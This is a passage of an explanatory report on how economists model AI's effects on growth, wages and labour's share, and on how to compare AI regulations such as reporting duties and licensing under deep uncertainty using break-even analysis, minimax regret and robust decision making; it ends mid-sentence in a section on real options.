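Parameters can also stay valid for longer in a more detailed model. Suppose a tenth of firms can easily replace staff time with software, with an elasticity of 5, and the rest can hardly do so, with an elasticity of 0.5. If all the firms are about the same size, a study of the whole industry will find an average of 0.95. If better AI then moves enough firms into the first group that it contains half of them, the average rises to 2.75. A model with one elasticity for the industry is now wrong, although neither group's elasticity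 has changed. A model that represents the two groups separately needs only a new count of the firms in each, which a survey can provide long before a break test can detect the change in the average.

Tabor, in *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, doubts that economists can take such stability for granted. Tabor argues that they assume a constant structure twice, when they write down the model and again when they estimate its parameters from decades of data, and that they rarely test whether those decades were stable. One of Tabor's examples is the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation. Models that assumed it was constant failed to explain why inflation fell so little after the 2008 financial crisis and why it stayed low when unemployment dropped in the 2010s. Studies that look for breaks in the curve often find several.

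Under Tabor's argument, some parameters may still last, but modellers have to show that they do. They could estimate an elasticity separately before and after an earlier jump, such as the spread of cloud computing, and see whether it held. Spending weights are the least likely to pass this test, because modellers calculate them from what people bought in the base year.

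## Models that let AI change the economy's structure

CGE modellers usually keep the weights of labour and capital in production fixed after calibration. Economists who study automation often use a task-based model, in which firms make output from many tasks, each done by labour or capital. When machines take over a task, the weights change, so automation can shift income from workers to the owners of capital without anyone recalibrating the model.

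### How a task moves from workers to machines

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a fairly standard version of the model. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Total output Y combines the quantities y of all tasks in the economy:

Y = (sum of ω^(1/σ) × y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

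Here ω is a task's share of spending in the base year, 2024, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ to 0.5, so firms can't easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. A law firm, for example, can't replace missing court appearances with extra contract reviews.

Either labour or capital can do a task:

y = A × α_L × labour + α_K × capital

A is the stock of ideas, which makes workers more productive at everything, and α_L and α_K are the productivities of labour and capital in that task. Because the two are perfect substitutes within a task, firms use whichever is cheaper. Capital does the task if

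r / α_K < w / (A × α_L)

where r is the rental cost of capital and w is the wage. If a lawyer's review of a contract costs $50 and software does the same job for $32, the software gets the work.

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income, and AI takes over tasks that account for a tenth of their pay, or 6 percent of all spending. Payments for these tasks now go to the owners of the software and computers. If AI does the work for 36 percent less, as in the contract example, and r stays the same, the tasks' share of spending becomes

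6 × 0.64^(1−σ) percent

At an elasticity of 0.5, the cheaper tasks account for 4.8 percent of spending, and the workers' share of income falls from 60 to 55.2 percent. At an elasticity of 2, firms buy so much more of the cheaper tasks that these tasks' share of spending rises to 9.4 percent, and the workers' share of income falls to 50.6 percent.

Workers lose these payments even if AI is only slightly cheaper than they are. With a cost saving of 1 percent, labour's share falls by about 6 percentage points, while total costs in the economy fall by only about 0.06 percent. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call innovations of this kind "so-so technologies". Larger cost savings are better for workers because they raise output per worker, and the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged rental cost,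 the whole productivity gain goes into wages.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In principle, the cost comparison determines which tasks machines do, but in practice Korinek and colleagues choose how far AI spreads and how much of its use automates tasks. The rest augments workers, who do the same tasks faster. The model then calculates the consequences for three possible futures, which have the following inputs.

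| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost when AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

They measure tasks by their share of total pay. For mid-2026, they put the first input at 14 percent, based on data on how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude at work, and the second at 10 percent, based on US Census Bureau surveys of firms. The 2030 values are assumptions.

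The first three inputs determine the gain in TFP. It is approximately labour's share of income, times the share of tasks affected, times the share of that work done with AI, times the gain on each use, which the model expresses as a logarithm. For the substantial scenario, a cost reduction of 36 percent is a logarithmic gain of 0.45, so

TFP gain = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent

GDP rises by more than this because automation raises the return on capital, which attracts investment.

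| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs, relative to no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
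| Wage in other jobs, relative to no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Cognitive jobs are those in management, the professions, sales and offices, which employ 62 percent of American workers. In the model, AI affects only these jobs, and people who lose them must look for work mostly in other occupations, such as construction or care.

Displaced workers in this model take time to find new jobs, whereas most CGE models move them immediately. An hour spent looking for work outside one's own group of occupations counts for only 17 percent as much as an hour spent looking inside it. Korinek and colleagues based this figure on how often Americans switched groups in 2010–19. They cut it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because many people would be searching at once for jobs that employers had not yet created. Wages in cognitive jobs also adjust slowly,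 each year closing half of the gap to the level that would clear the market.

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, because workers get three quarters of their former share of an economy that is a third larger. Owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' total income at its no-AI level would require transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

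### Which assumptions matter most

The task elasticity has a large effect on labour's share. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of this elasticity range from below 1 to above 1. Their robustness tests vary the supply of capital and the rigidity of wages but keep the elasticity at 0.5. Their equation for labour's share, with an unchanged rental cost of capital, gives 49 percent in the extreme scenario at an elasticity of 0.5, 44 percent at 1 and 36 percent at 1.5.

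The value of 0.5 is also doubtful for some choices between AI and human work. Korinek and colleagues apply it even when both do the same task, so the model assumes that a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer are as hard to substitute for each other as two different kinds of work. But someone whose contract was reviewed by reliable software seldom needs a lawyer to review it again. In the model, people lose this work only because the scenario sets how much of it AI does, and cheaper AI would not change that amount.

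Whether wages rise or fall can depend on the supply of capital. In the main results, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental rate.

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Capital grows 1% | Capital grows 3% | Unlimited capital at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 21.3% | 32.4% | 43.3% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +30.1% |
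| Labour's share of income | 41.2% | 45.2% | 49.1% |

If firms can't quickly get enough computers and data centres, capital becomes expensive and its owners take more of the gain. Five years of saving at historical rates would add less capital than the middle column implies. Korinek and colleagues chose the higher figure because investors around the world finance AI computing capacity, which can be built within a year or two.

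How fast wages adjust mostly determines whether cognitive workers suffer through lower pay or through unemployment. With fully flexible wages, pay in cognitive jobs ends up 42 percent lower than without AI in the extreme scenario, and unemployment among these workers is only 2.6 percent. If wages adjust slowly, so that the wage gap takes about seven years to halve, pay is 3 percent higher than without AI, but unemployment is 24 percent.

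Korinek and colleagues list several things they left out, including catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crises. In their model, job losses don't reduce consumer spending, so unemployment can't cause a recession that creates more unemployment. All workers within each group earn the same wage, and somebody who changes groups immediately earns the new group's wage, although research on displaced workers finds lasting earnings losses. The model also assumes that robots don't improve quickly, which is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030. A breakthrough in robotics would undermine the results for non-cognitive jobs, because the large wage gains there depend on AI not doing that work.

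The model also has little room for AI to speed up its own development. More ideas raise workers' productivity but don't make AI better at automating tasks. In the extreme scenario, research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because it still requires physical work such as laboratory experiments. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the innovation effect is probably a lower bound.

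### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and converted the answers into model inputs. The median respondent expected AI to do six of eight listed tasks as well as a skilled professional by 2030. The tasks ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents thought people would use AI for 40 percent of the work it could do, that AI would cut the time for a suitable task by a third, and that a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

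When these answers are run through the model, the median result is GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of respondents implied GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent. The model results cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. Korinek and colleagues also kept the remaining inputs, such as the supply of capital, at the substantial scenario's values, which makes a result close to that scenario more likely. The survey is useful evidence of what the public expects but not of what AI will do. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time at all on a task suited to it, and 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

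### One formula, two answers

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the gain from AI over ten years with a similar multiplication, based on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small cost saving on one task raises aggregate productivity by the saving times the task's share of output. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth*, a response to an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from the MIT Stone Center, a research centre on work and inequality, compares the inputs.

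| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of those tasks' costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |

The two products are

Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66 percent

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8 percent

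Spread over ten years, these are about 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year. All four inputs are higher in Aghion and Bunel's version, none by more than a factor of three, and together they give an answer ten times as large. On a log scale, the exposure estimate accounts for almost half of the gap and the profitable share for a third.

Acemoglu's exposure figure is close to estimates that rate individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel instead use a study that rates the abilities each job requires. It estimates the share of jobs exposed to AI, which they assume is close to the exposed share of GDP. AI may well have the abilities a job requires without being able to do most of the job's tasks, so their 60 percent figure probably overstates what AI could do when they wrote. It may be more accurate for AI in 2034.

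Both figures for the profitable share come from research on computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that AI was worth its cost for 23 percent of the suitable tasks in US firms. Acemoglu uses that figure, which implies that ten years of falling prices will make no more tasks profitable. That is hard to defend. Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent assumes that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year. If they fall by 50 percent a year, the share is about 80 percent according to the same research, and the TFP gain rises from 6.8 to 10.9 percent. Zhu estimates that the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, which is between these two rates, although image software and chatbots may have different costs.

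Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual growth, using the lowest and highest published values for each input. They also made an estimate based on earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year as electricity spread in the 1920s, and in the US it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent during the computer boom of 1996–2007. An AI wave of similar size would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. This range is closer to the result from their own inputs than to the result from Acemoglu's, but they compared AI only with two technologies that turned out to be very important.

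Haskel and Corrado call the general approach "task accounting". They report that published estimates for the next decade, most of which use this approach, range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year.

### When investment sets the pace

In these estimates, analysts decide in advance how far AI will spread. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model in which the economy's own investment determines it. Each year, the economy spends part of its output on chips, data centres and research. The cost of a unit of "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better software, is

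cost = 1 / (H × S)

where H is the computing power that a dollar of hardware provides and S is the improvement from better algorithms. Research spending raises both, with limits set by physics.

Developers can use effective compute to train larger models or to run existing ones for longer. Running a model longer can substitute for some training:

capability = training compute × (extra running compute)^(1/m)

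The value of m is between 1 and 2. When m is 2, giving a model 100 times as much computing power to work on a problem has the same effect as ten times as much training. As capability rises, AI can do more tasks, and more computing power provides more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. Higher output then pays for more AI investment, so growth can accelerate.

GATE therefore allows a change in the growth rate that CGE modellers usually rule out. It depends heavily on the relationship between effective compute and the share of human work that AI can do, which nobody has observed over its full range. If data or reliability limit AI more than computing power does, the model would overstate automation. The list of tasks is also fixed, so people can't move into new kinds of work. Displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. A single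 imaginary planner chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time, so the results show what would be worth investing under the model's assumptions. Real companies may invest much less, or more if they are racing one another.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens if AI eventually does everything people can do, which is how Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that better technology can automate increasingly complex ones. Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in capital. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can fall before then if automation outpaces investment and makes labor too abundant.

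*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises scenarios that differ in whether the complexity of tasks has an upper limit. With no limit, output grows by about 2 percent a year. With a limit, full automation arrives within 20 years in one scenario and within 5 in another. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how tasks are distributed by complexity, which statistical offices do not measure today. Past data can hardly distinguish an economy with no limit from one whose limit is still far off, because both could have had the same growth up to now.

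AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary on such forecasts, reports a 25-fold difference between scenarios by Korinek in which growth reaches 18 percent a year and Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71 percent productivity gain over ten years. That ratio divides an annual rate by a ten-year total. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07 percentage points a year, so if growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, the extra growth in Korinek's scenarios is more than 200 times as large.

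### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 47 percent chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "moderate" scenario, in which it can complete coding tasks that take a person five days and run partly autonomous laboratories. They gave 14 percent to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can run a business as well as a good chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and factory work, and the remaining 39 percent to slower progress.

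Their economic forecasts were much less dramatic. The median economist expected US growth of about 2.5 percent a year through 2050, or 3.5 percent if progress is rapid. Even the rapid figure is below the 5.4 percent in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, although the survey's rapid scenario includes capable robots and theirs does not. The economists differ from the model mainly in how fast they expect better AI to raise output. They mentioned slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, and jobs that still need people. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, which has no precedent.

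They were still very uncertain. Under rapid progress, their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. The median forecast was that 55 percent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025, with AI causing about half of the fall. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by then, a share last seen in 1939.

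### Could anyone have tested these models?

Dixon and Rimmer could compare their CGE baselines with what later happened. The most natural test for task-based models would be an earlier wave of automation. For example, an economist could enter the share of tasks that computers took over after 1987 and see whether the model reproduces the fall in labour's share of income. Korinek and colleagues use recent US data to set the model's normal conditions, but they don't report such a test.

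One of the inputs Korinek and colleagues use suggests that such a test would have been hard to pass. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automated tasks from 1947 to 1987, but that there were only about half as many new tasks as automated ones from 1987 to 2017. A forecaster who used the earlier ratio in 1987 would have predicted no net loss of work to machines. Korinek and colleagues use the later ratio for their modest scenario, although it may not hold for AI.

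Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, uses a formula that is easier to check against the past because it needs only four numbers. But an economist using it in 1995 would have had to guess how many tasks computers would make profitable to automate by 2005. Running the formula now with the actual numbers would test the multiplication, but not whether economists can choose the right inputs in advance.

GATE leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, so it can't reproduce the growth of the decades before AI mattered. Parts of it rest on data, such as the finding that the computing power needed to train a neural network to a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. However, no country has yet automated a large part of its work with AI, so there is no data to test the rest against.

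Newer data will help only slowly, because Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027.

### Using these models to assess a rule

None of the growth models described so far includes a variable for the cost of complying with regulation. An analyst can still represent a rule's effect indirectly by assuming that it reduces AI use. If a rule cuts AI use by a tenth, the TFP formula gives a gain that is a tenth smaller. The table shows what this would cost an economy that produces $30 trillion a year.

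| Inputs | TFP gain from AI | Lost output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, after ten years | 0.66% | $20 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, 2030 | 0.72% | $22 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 2030 | 3.2% | $97 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel, after ten years | 6.8% | $205 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 2030 | 14.4% | $430 billion |

The same rule costs about 20 times as much with the last set of inputs as with the first. These figures leave out lost investment, which would raise them all, and any benefit of the rule. The reduction of a tenth is also an assumption. To estimate it, analysts would need to know how much firms would cut their use of AI when compliance raises its cost, which is the same elasticity problem as in a CGE model. Korinek and colleagues' model can't be used to estimate this because the spread of AI in it depends only on time.

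Requiring people to make decisions with AI's help, instead of leaving them to software, would change a different input, the share of AI use that automates tasks. If this requirement lowered the share from 75 to 50 percent in the substantial scenario, the paper's equations without unemployment would give a GDP gain of 7.4 percent instead of 8.9, and a labour share of 57.3 percent instead of 56.1. The TFP gain would stay the same, because Korinek and colleagues assume that AI saves equally much whether it automates a task or augments a worker. The GDP gain is smaller only because firms invest in less capital. These figures leave out the main drawback of such a rule, that a person may add expense without improving the decision. To include it, an analyst would also have to lower the cost saving.

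GATE's developers say that users could extend the model to study taxes, subsidies and labour regulation. The existing version already lets users reduce research spending below the best level for society. A tax on computing power would be fairly easy to add, since it raises the price of effective compute. With a 10 percent tax, the same spending would buy about 9 percent less computing power. Algorithmic progress at the rate mentioned above would make up for that in one to two months. The delay would be longer if the tax also reduced spending on better algorithms.

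Some recent models include a policy variable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) distinguishes workers whom AI can replace, workers who build AI, and all other workers. Because AI competes directly with the first group, their wages fall with its price, while the wages of those who build AI rise faster than GDP. A government can tax the builders to compensate the replaced workers, or cap the price of AI if a single company controls it. Keeping replaced workers at their old level of consumption requires a tax rate that rises at first as AI improves and later falls, because the economy becomes rich enough to compensate them with a smaller share of other people's wages. Sharing the gains equally requires a rate that keeps rising. A price cap leads to earlier use of AI, which increases total output but also speeds up the loss of work.

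Taxes on wages cause no economic harm in Jackson and Kanik's model, because everyone supplies the same amount of labour whatever the pay. Actual taxes can discourage work, so the model is a more reliable guide to which groups could compensate which others than to how much economic harm the taxes would cause.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, come closer to a full policy assessment. They added AI to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate, and calculated the carbon tax that would maximise welfare under two futures. In one, AI has effects like those of earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year from mid-century. In the other, AI causes something like a second Industrial Revolution, and income per person grows by 4.1 percent in 2100.

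| Best carbon tax in 2100 | Dollars per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 356 |
| AI like earlier information technology | 291 |
| AI like the Industrial Revolution | 557 |

In the milder future, AI helps people adapt to a warmer climate by more than it adds to the damage, so the best tax is lower than without AI. In the stronger one, extra growth raises emissions so much that the best tax is over 50 percent higher. The tax reduces the climate costs caused by AI from about a fifth of its economic gains to 3.6 percent in the milder future, and from about a quarter to 1.1 percent in the stronger one. A government can therefore see that the tax is worth having in both futures, though at different levels. The climate model already included a tax and evidence on how emissions respond to the carbon price. People assessing AI rules lack comparable evidence on how compliance costs affect the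 use of AI or the harm it causes.

The Forecasting Research Institute took a more direct approach and asked its economists to estimate the effects of six policies. Under rapid AI progress, they expected a retraining programme to raise GDP growth in 2030 by 0.2 percentage points and add about 2.8 million people to the workforce. They expected a universal basic income to lower the share of people in the workforce by 2 percentage points. None of the six policies resembles a safety rule or a duty to audit algorithms. Forecasters could estimate the effects of those too, but their estimates would be judgements, without equations that others could check.

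### Scenarios without probabilities

Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". They explain that published estimates span orders of magnitude and come from different methods, so a model is most useful for making the assumptions comparable. Anyone who disagrees with the extreme scenario then has to say which input is wrong. Korinek and colleagues add that today's data can't exclude any of the three scenarios, but most of the inputs are measurable, so data will eventually show which is closest.

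Probabilities could also give a false impression of precision. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute assigned probabilities to different levels of AI ability. Using those probabilities to weight the model's scenarios (39 percent for modest, 47 percent for substantial and 14 percent for extreme) gives an average GDP gain of 9 percent in 2030, half of it from the extreme scenario. But the economists expected much less growth from each level of ability than the model gives, so the 9 percent represents neither their view nor Korinek and colleagues'.

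AI Frontiers also argues against averaging the forecasts or choosing one camp. It traces the disagreement to three questions: whether AI can do hard tasks that lack a clear measure of success, whether institutions will slow its use, and whether it can produce new ideas. It recommends that governments watch indicators of each, such as wage gaps between occupations, AI use in regulated industries and patents per dollar of research.

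However, officials who must decide on a rule now can't wait for these indicators, and they will weigh the scenarios even if nobody publishes weights. Someone who treats all three as equally likely gets an average GDP gain of 14 percent, and someone who takes the middle scenario as the forecast gets 8 percent. People often treat the middle option as the most likely, and the comparison with the public survey may encourage this. Choosing which scenarios to include is also a judgement about likelihood. All three have higher GDP than the path without AI, so an official who looks only at these scenarios won't consider an AI investment crash or a major accident.

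Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to prove wrong. If GDP in 2030 is 5 percent above the no-AI path, nobody will be able to show that the three scenarios were a poor guide, since the outcome lies between two of them. The economists in the survey gave forecasts and ranges that anyone can score against the 2030 figures. Over several surveys, governments could learn whose forecasts deserve more trust.

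Probabilities are easier to justify for some inputs than for whole scenarios. The Census Bureau regularly measures how many firms use AI, so forecasters can use several years of data to estimate a range for 2030 and later check how accurate it was. Nobody has comparable data on how many new tasks AI will create for people, so a probability for that input would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever supplied it.

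## Choosing a rule when the models disagree

Officials may have to choose a rule while estimates of AI's effects still differ tenfold and experts don't agree on a model or on the probability of each outcome. Decision analysts call this deep uncertainty. An assessment can still guide the choice if it shows how each option performs under several models and which disagreements would change the decision.

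### Three options and three scenarios

Suppose a government can adopt no rule for the most capable AI systems, require their developers to report safety tests and serious incidents, or require a licence before a system goes on sale. The table gives made-up figures for each option's total net benefit, in billions of dollars, compared with having no rule.

| Option | Modest AI change | Substantial AI change | Extreme AI change |
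|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting duty | −1 | 2 | 10 |
| Licensing | −6 | 1 | 30 |

If AI changes the economy only modestly, both rules cost more than they are worth. If the change is extreme, licensing is worth three times as much as reporting. This assumes that licensing stops dangerous systems before release, while reports often arrive after the harm has begun.

Suppose officials put the probabilities of the three scenarios at 60, 30 and 10 percent. The expected value of an option is the average of its results, weighted by these probabilities:

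reporting = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0

licensing = 0.6 × (−6) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = −0.3

The reporting duty has the highest expected value, but officials can rely on that result only if they trust the probabilities. Nobody has a record of past AI transformations from which to calculate them.

### How likely must extreme change be?

Break-even analysis avoids some of this difficulty. Analysts work out the value of an uncertain number at which the decision would change, so officials need to judge only whether the true number is above or below it.

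In the example, licensing is worth 20 more than reporting if change is extreme, 5 less if it is modest and 1 less if it is substantial. Licensing therefore has the higher expected value when

20 × P(extreme) > 5 × P(modest) + 1 × P(substantial)

If modest change stays twice as likely as substantial change, licensing has a higher expected value than reporting once the probability of extreme change passes about 15.5 percent. That threshold falls to about 5 percent if modest change is impossible and rises to 20 percent if substantial change is impossible. Above 20 percent, licensing therefore has the higher expected value regardless of how likely the other two scenarios are relative to each other.

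Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent to slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. If officials used these numbers for the three scenarios, licensing would be ahead, at $2.3 billion against $1.95 billion, even though 14 percent is below the 15.5 percent threshold. This is because modest change, where licensing loses most, would be less likely than substantial change. The economists' probabilities describe what AI can do rather than how much the economy changes, so the calculation only illustrates how easily the ranking can switch.

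Analysts can find a threshold for any number in the table. At the original probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, licensing would beat reporting only if it were worth more than $43 billion in the extreme case, instead of $30 billion.

The method also helps when nobody can put a price on a benefit. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending and regulation, suggests calculating how much such a benefit would need to be worth for a proposal to break even. California's assessment put no dollar value on the benefits of its automated-decision rules, which it expected to cost $125 million to $250 million a year after the first year. If the rules gave 5 million people a year a useful notice or explanation, each person would need to value it at $25 to $50 for the rules to break even. Officials may find that easier to judge than the total value of fairer decisions.

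Break-even analysis settles a question only when the threshold is well outside the disputed range. California's package came close to meeting this condition, because it had to prevent only about 1 percent of cybercrime losses to cover its direct costs in 2036. A threshold of 15.5 percent for the probability of extreme change is much less helpful, because well-informed people disagree about whether that probability is 5 percent or 30 percent.

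### Minimax regret

Another approach needs no probabilities. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, a 2025 paper on computing such choices, credits it to work by Wald in 1950, Savage in 1954 and Manski in 2004. The regret of an option in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best available option there:

regret = best net benefit in the scenario − net benefit of the chosen option

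Under the minimax regret criterion, officials choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an option's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the best choice across all possible states of the world.

| Option | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
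| Reporting duty | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Licensing | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Licensing is the minimax regret choice, although it has the lowest expected value of the three options. An official who chooses it gives up at most $6 billion, while one who chooses reporting could give up $20 billion.

This result relies on licensing working well in the extreme case. If licensing instead delays the release of valuable products and so costs $20 billion there, reporting becomes the best option in that case. The largest regrets are then $10 billion for no rule, $1 billion for reporting and $30 billion for licensing, so the minimax regret choice switches to reporting. Reporting remains the choice as long as licensing is worth less than $16 billion in the extreme case. If analysts can't tell whether licensing would work, they can include both versions of the extreme case as separate scenarios. The choice is then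 reporting, with a largest regret of $20 billion, compared with $30 billion for each of the other options.

An older criterion, maximin, selects the option with the best worst outcome. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, calls it often too conservative and regards minimax regret as less so. Maximin can also mislead in regulatory assessments, because they report differences from a baseline and leave out harm in the baseline itself. In the first table, it selects the option of having no rule, whose worst result is 0. But if extreme change without a rule would cause $50 billion of harm, the actual outcomes in that column are −50, −40 and −20, and maximin selects licensing. The regrets don't change, because the $50 billion cancels out when analysts subtract one option from another.

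A weakness of minimax regret is that its result can depend on an option that the rule itself rejects. Suppose the government adds a fourth option, repealing an existing safety rule, which is worth 15 under modest change, 0 under substantial change and −30 under extreme change. Minimax regret rejects repeal because its largest regret is 60. But repeal is the best option under modest change, so adding it raises the regret of licensing in that case from 6 to 21. Reporting, whose largest regret is still 20, then becomes the choice. An agency could therefore steer the result by choosing which options to include. Analysts can check for this by repeating the calculation without each rejected option in turn.

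### Robust decision making

Minimax regret ranks a given set of options. Robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, also helps to improve them. Lempert and Popper say that it grew out of their work in the early 1990s on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. Meanwhile, Steve Bankes, a RAND computer scientist, was studying how to use imperfect models in policy decisions. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggest asking which actions today would be consistent with long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

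The work starts when people propose a strategy. A computer runs it through many plausible futures, each with different assumptions, to find those in which it fails. Algorithms then sort the results to find what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. People use the findings to revise the strategy and test it again. Lempert (2015) recommends looking for robust strategies, which do reasonably well in many futures, rather than the best strategy for one future. The strategies may adapt as new information arrives.

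In the example, analysts could compare licensing with reporting for every probability of extreme change from 0 to 30 percent and every value of licensing in the extreme case from −$20 billion to +$30 billion. If the other figures stay the same, and modest change stays twice as likely as substantial change, licensing has the higher expected value in about 7 percent of the combinations. In all of these, the probability of extreme change is above 15.5 percent and the value of licensing in that case is above about $18.6 billion. The 7 percent depends on the ranges the analysts chose, so it is not the probability that licensing is better. The two conditions are more useful, because licensing needs both a fairly high chance of extreme change and good evidence that it would work, and stronger evidence for one can't fully make up for weak evidence for the other.

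The next step is to design a better licence. In *Shaping the Future* (2005), Popper, Lempert and Bankes describe a "safety valve" for climate policy that keeps emissions cuts going but stops them from becoming too expensive. A licensing law could have a similar feature, such as automatic approval if the regulator misses a deadline. Suppose this limits the loss from delays to $2 billion, but reduces the benefit where licensing works from $30 billion to $25 billion because some dangerous systems get through. When the table includes both versions of the extreme case, the revised licence has a largest regret of 12, compared with 20 for reporting and 30 for the original licence. The redesign would therefore give the government a reason to prefer licensing.

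### Climate policy and Lima's water supply

Climate economists have used these criteria because their models disagree about the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combined parts of published models into 100 different structures and derived candidate policies from them. The researchers tested each candidate across a range of possible futures and ranked the policies by their largest regret. They averaged over uncertain numbers within each structure but gave no probabilities to the structures themselves. The policies ranked most robust cut emissions faster.

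*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes an application closer to AI. In a 2016 study, Cai and Sanstad used minimax regret to examine cuts in carbon emissions from energy when economists disagree about how technology will develop.

No official had to act on these researchers' recommendations. The water utility of Lima, Peru, used robust decision making for an actual investment plan, with a long list of projects and no reliable forecast of rainfall or demand. Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, report that the utility could keep supplies reliable without all the projects and save about a quarter of the investment, more than $600 million. The analysis also let the utility postpone lower-priority projects until it knew more about the climate and demand, and drew its attention to pricing and to using less water.

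Lima's planners had decades of river and rainfall records, and they knew what a reservoir would do once built. People assessing AI rules are uncertain about both the future and the effect of the rule, so they should expect wider ranges and less clear results.

### When waiting pays

Lima's utility could postpone a reservoir and build it later. A government can also postpone a rule, and the option to decide later can be valuable if the rule is hard to reverse. Economists calculate this value with real options analysis.

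In the example, suppose that two years of experience would show which scenario is under way, and that the government could then switch to the best option for it. Each option's costs and benefits accrue evenly over ten years, so a fifth of them arise in the first two. The probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 percent again. Knowing the scenario is worth

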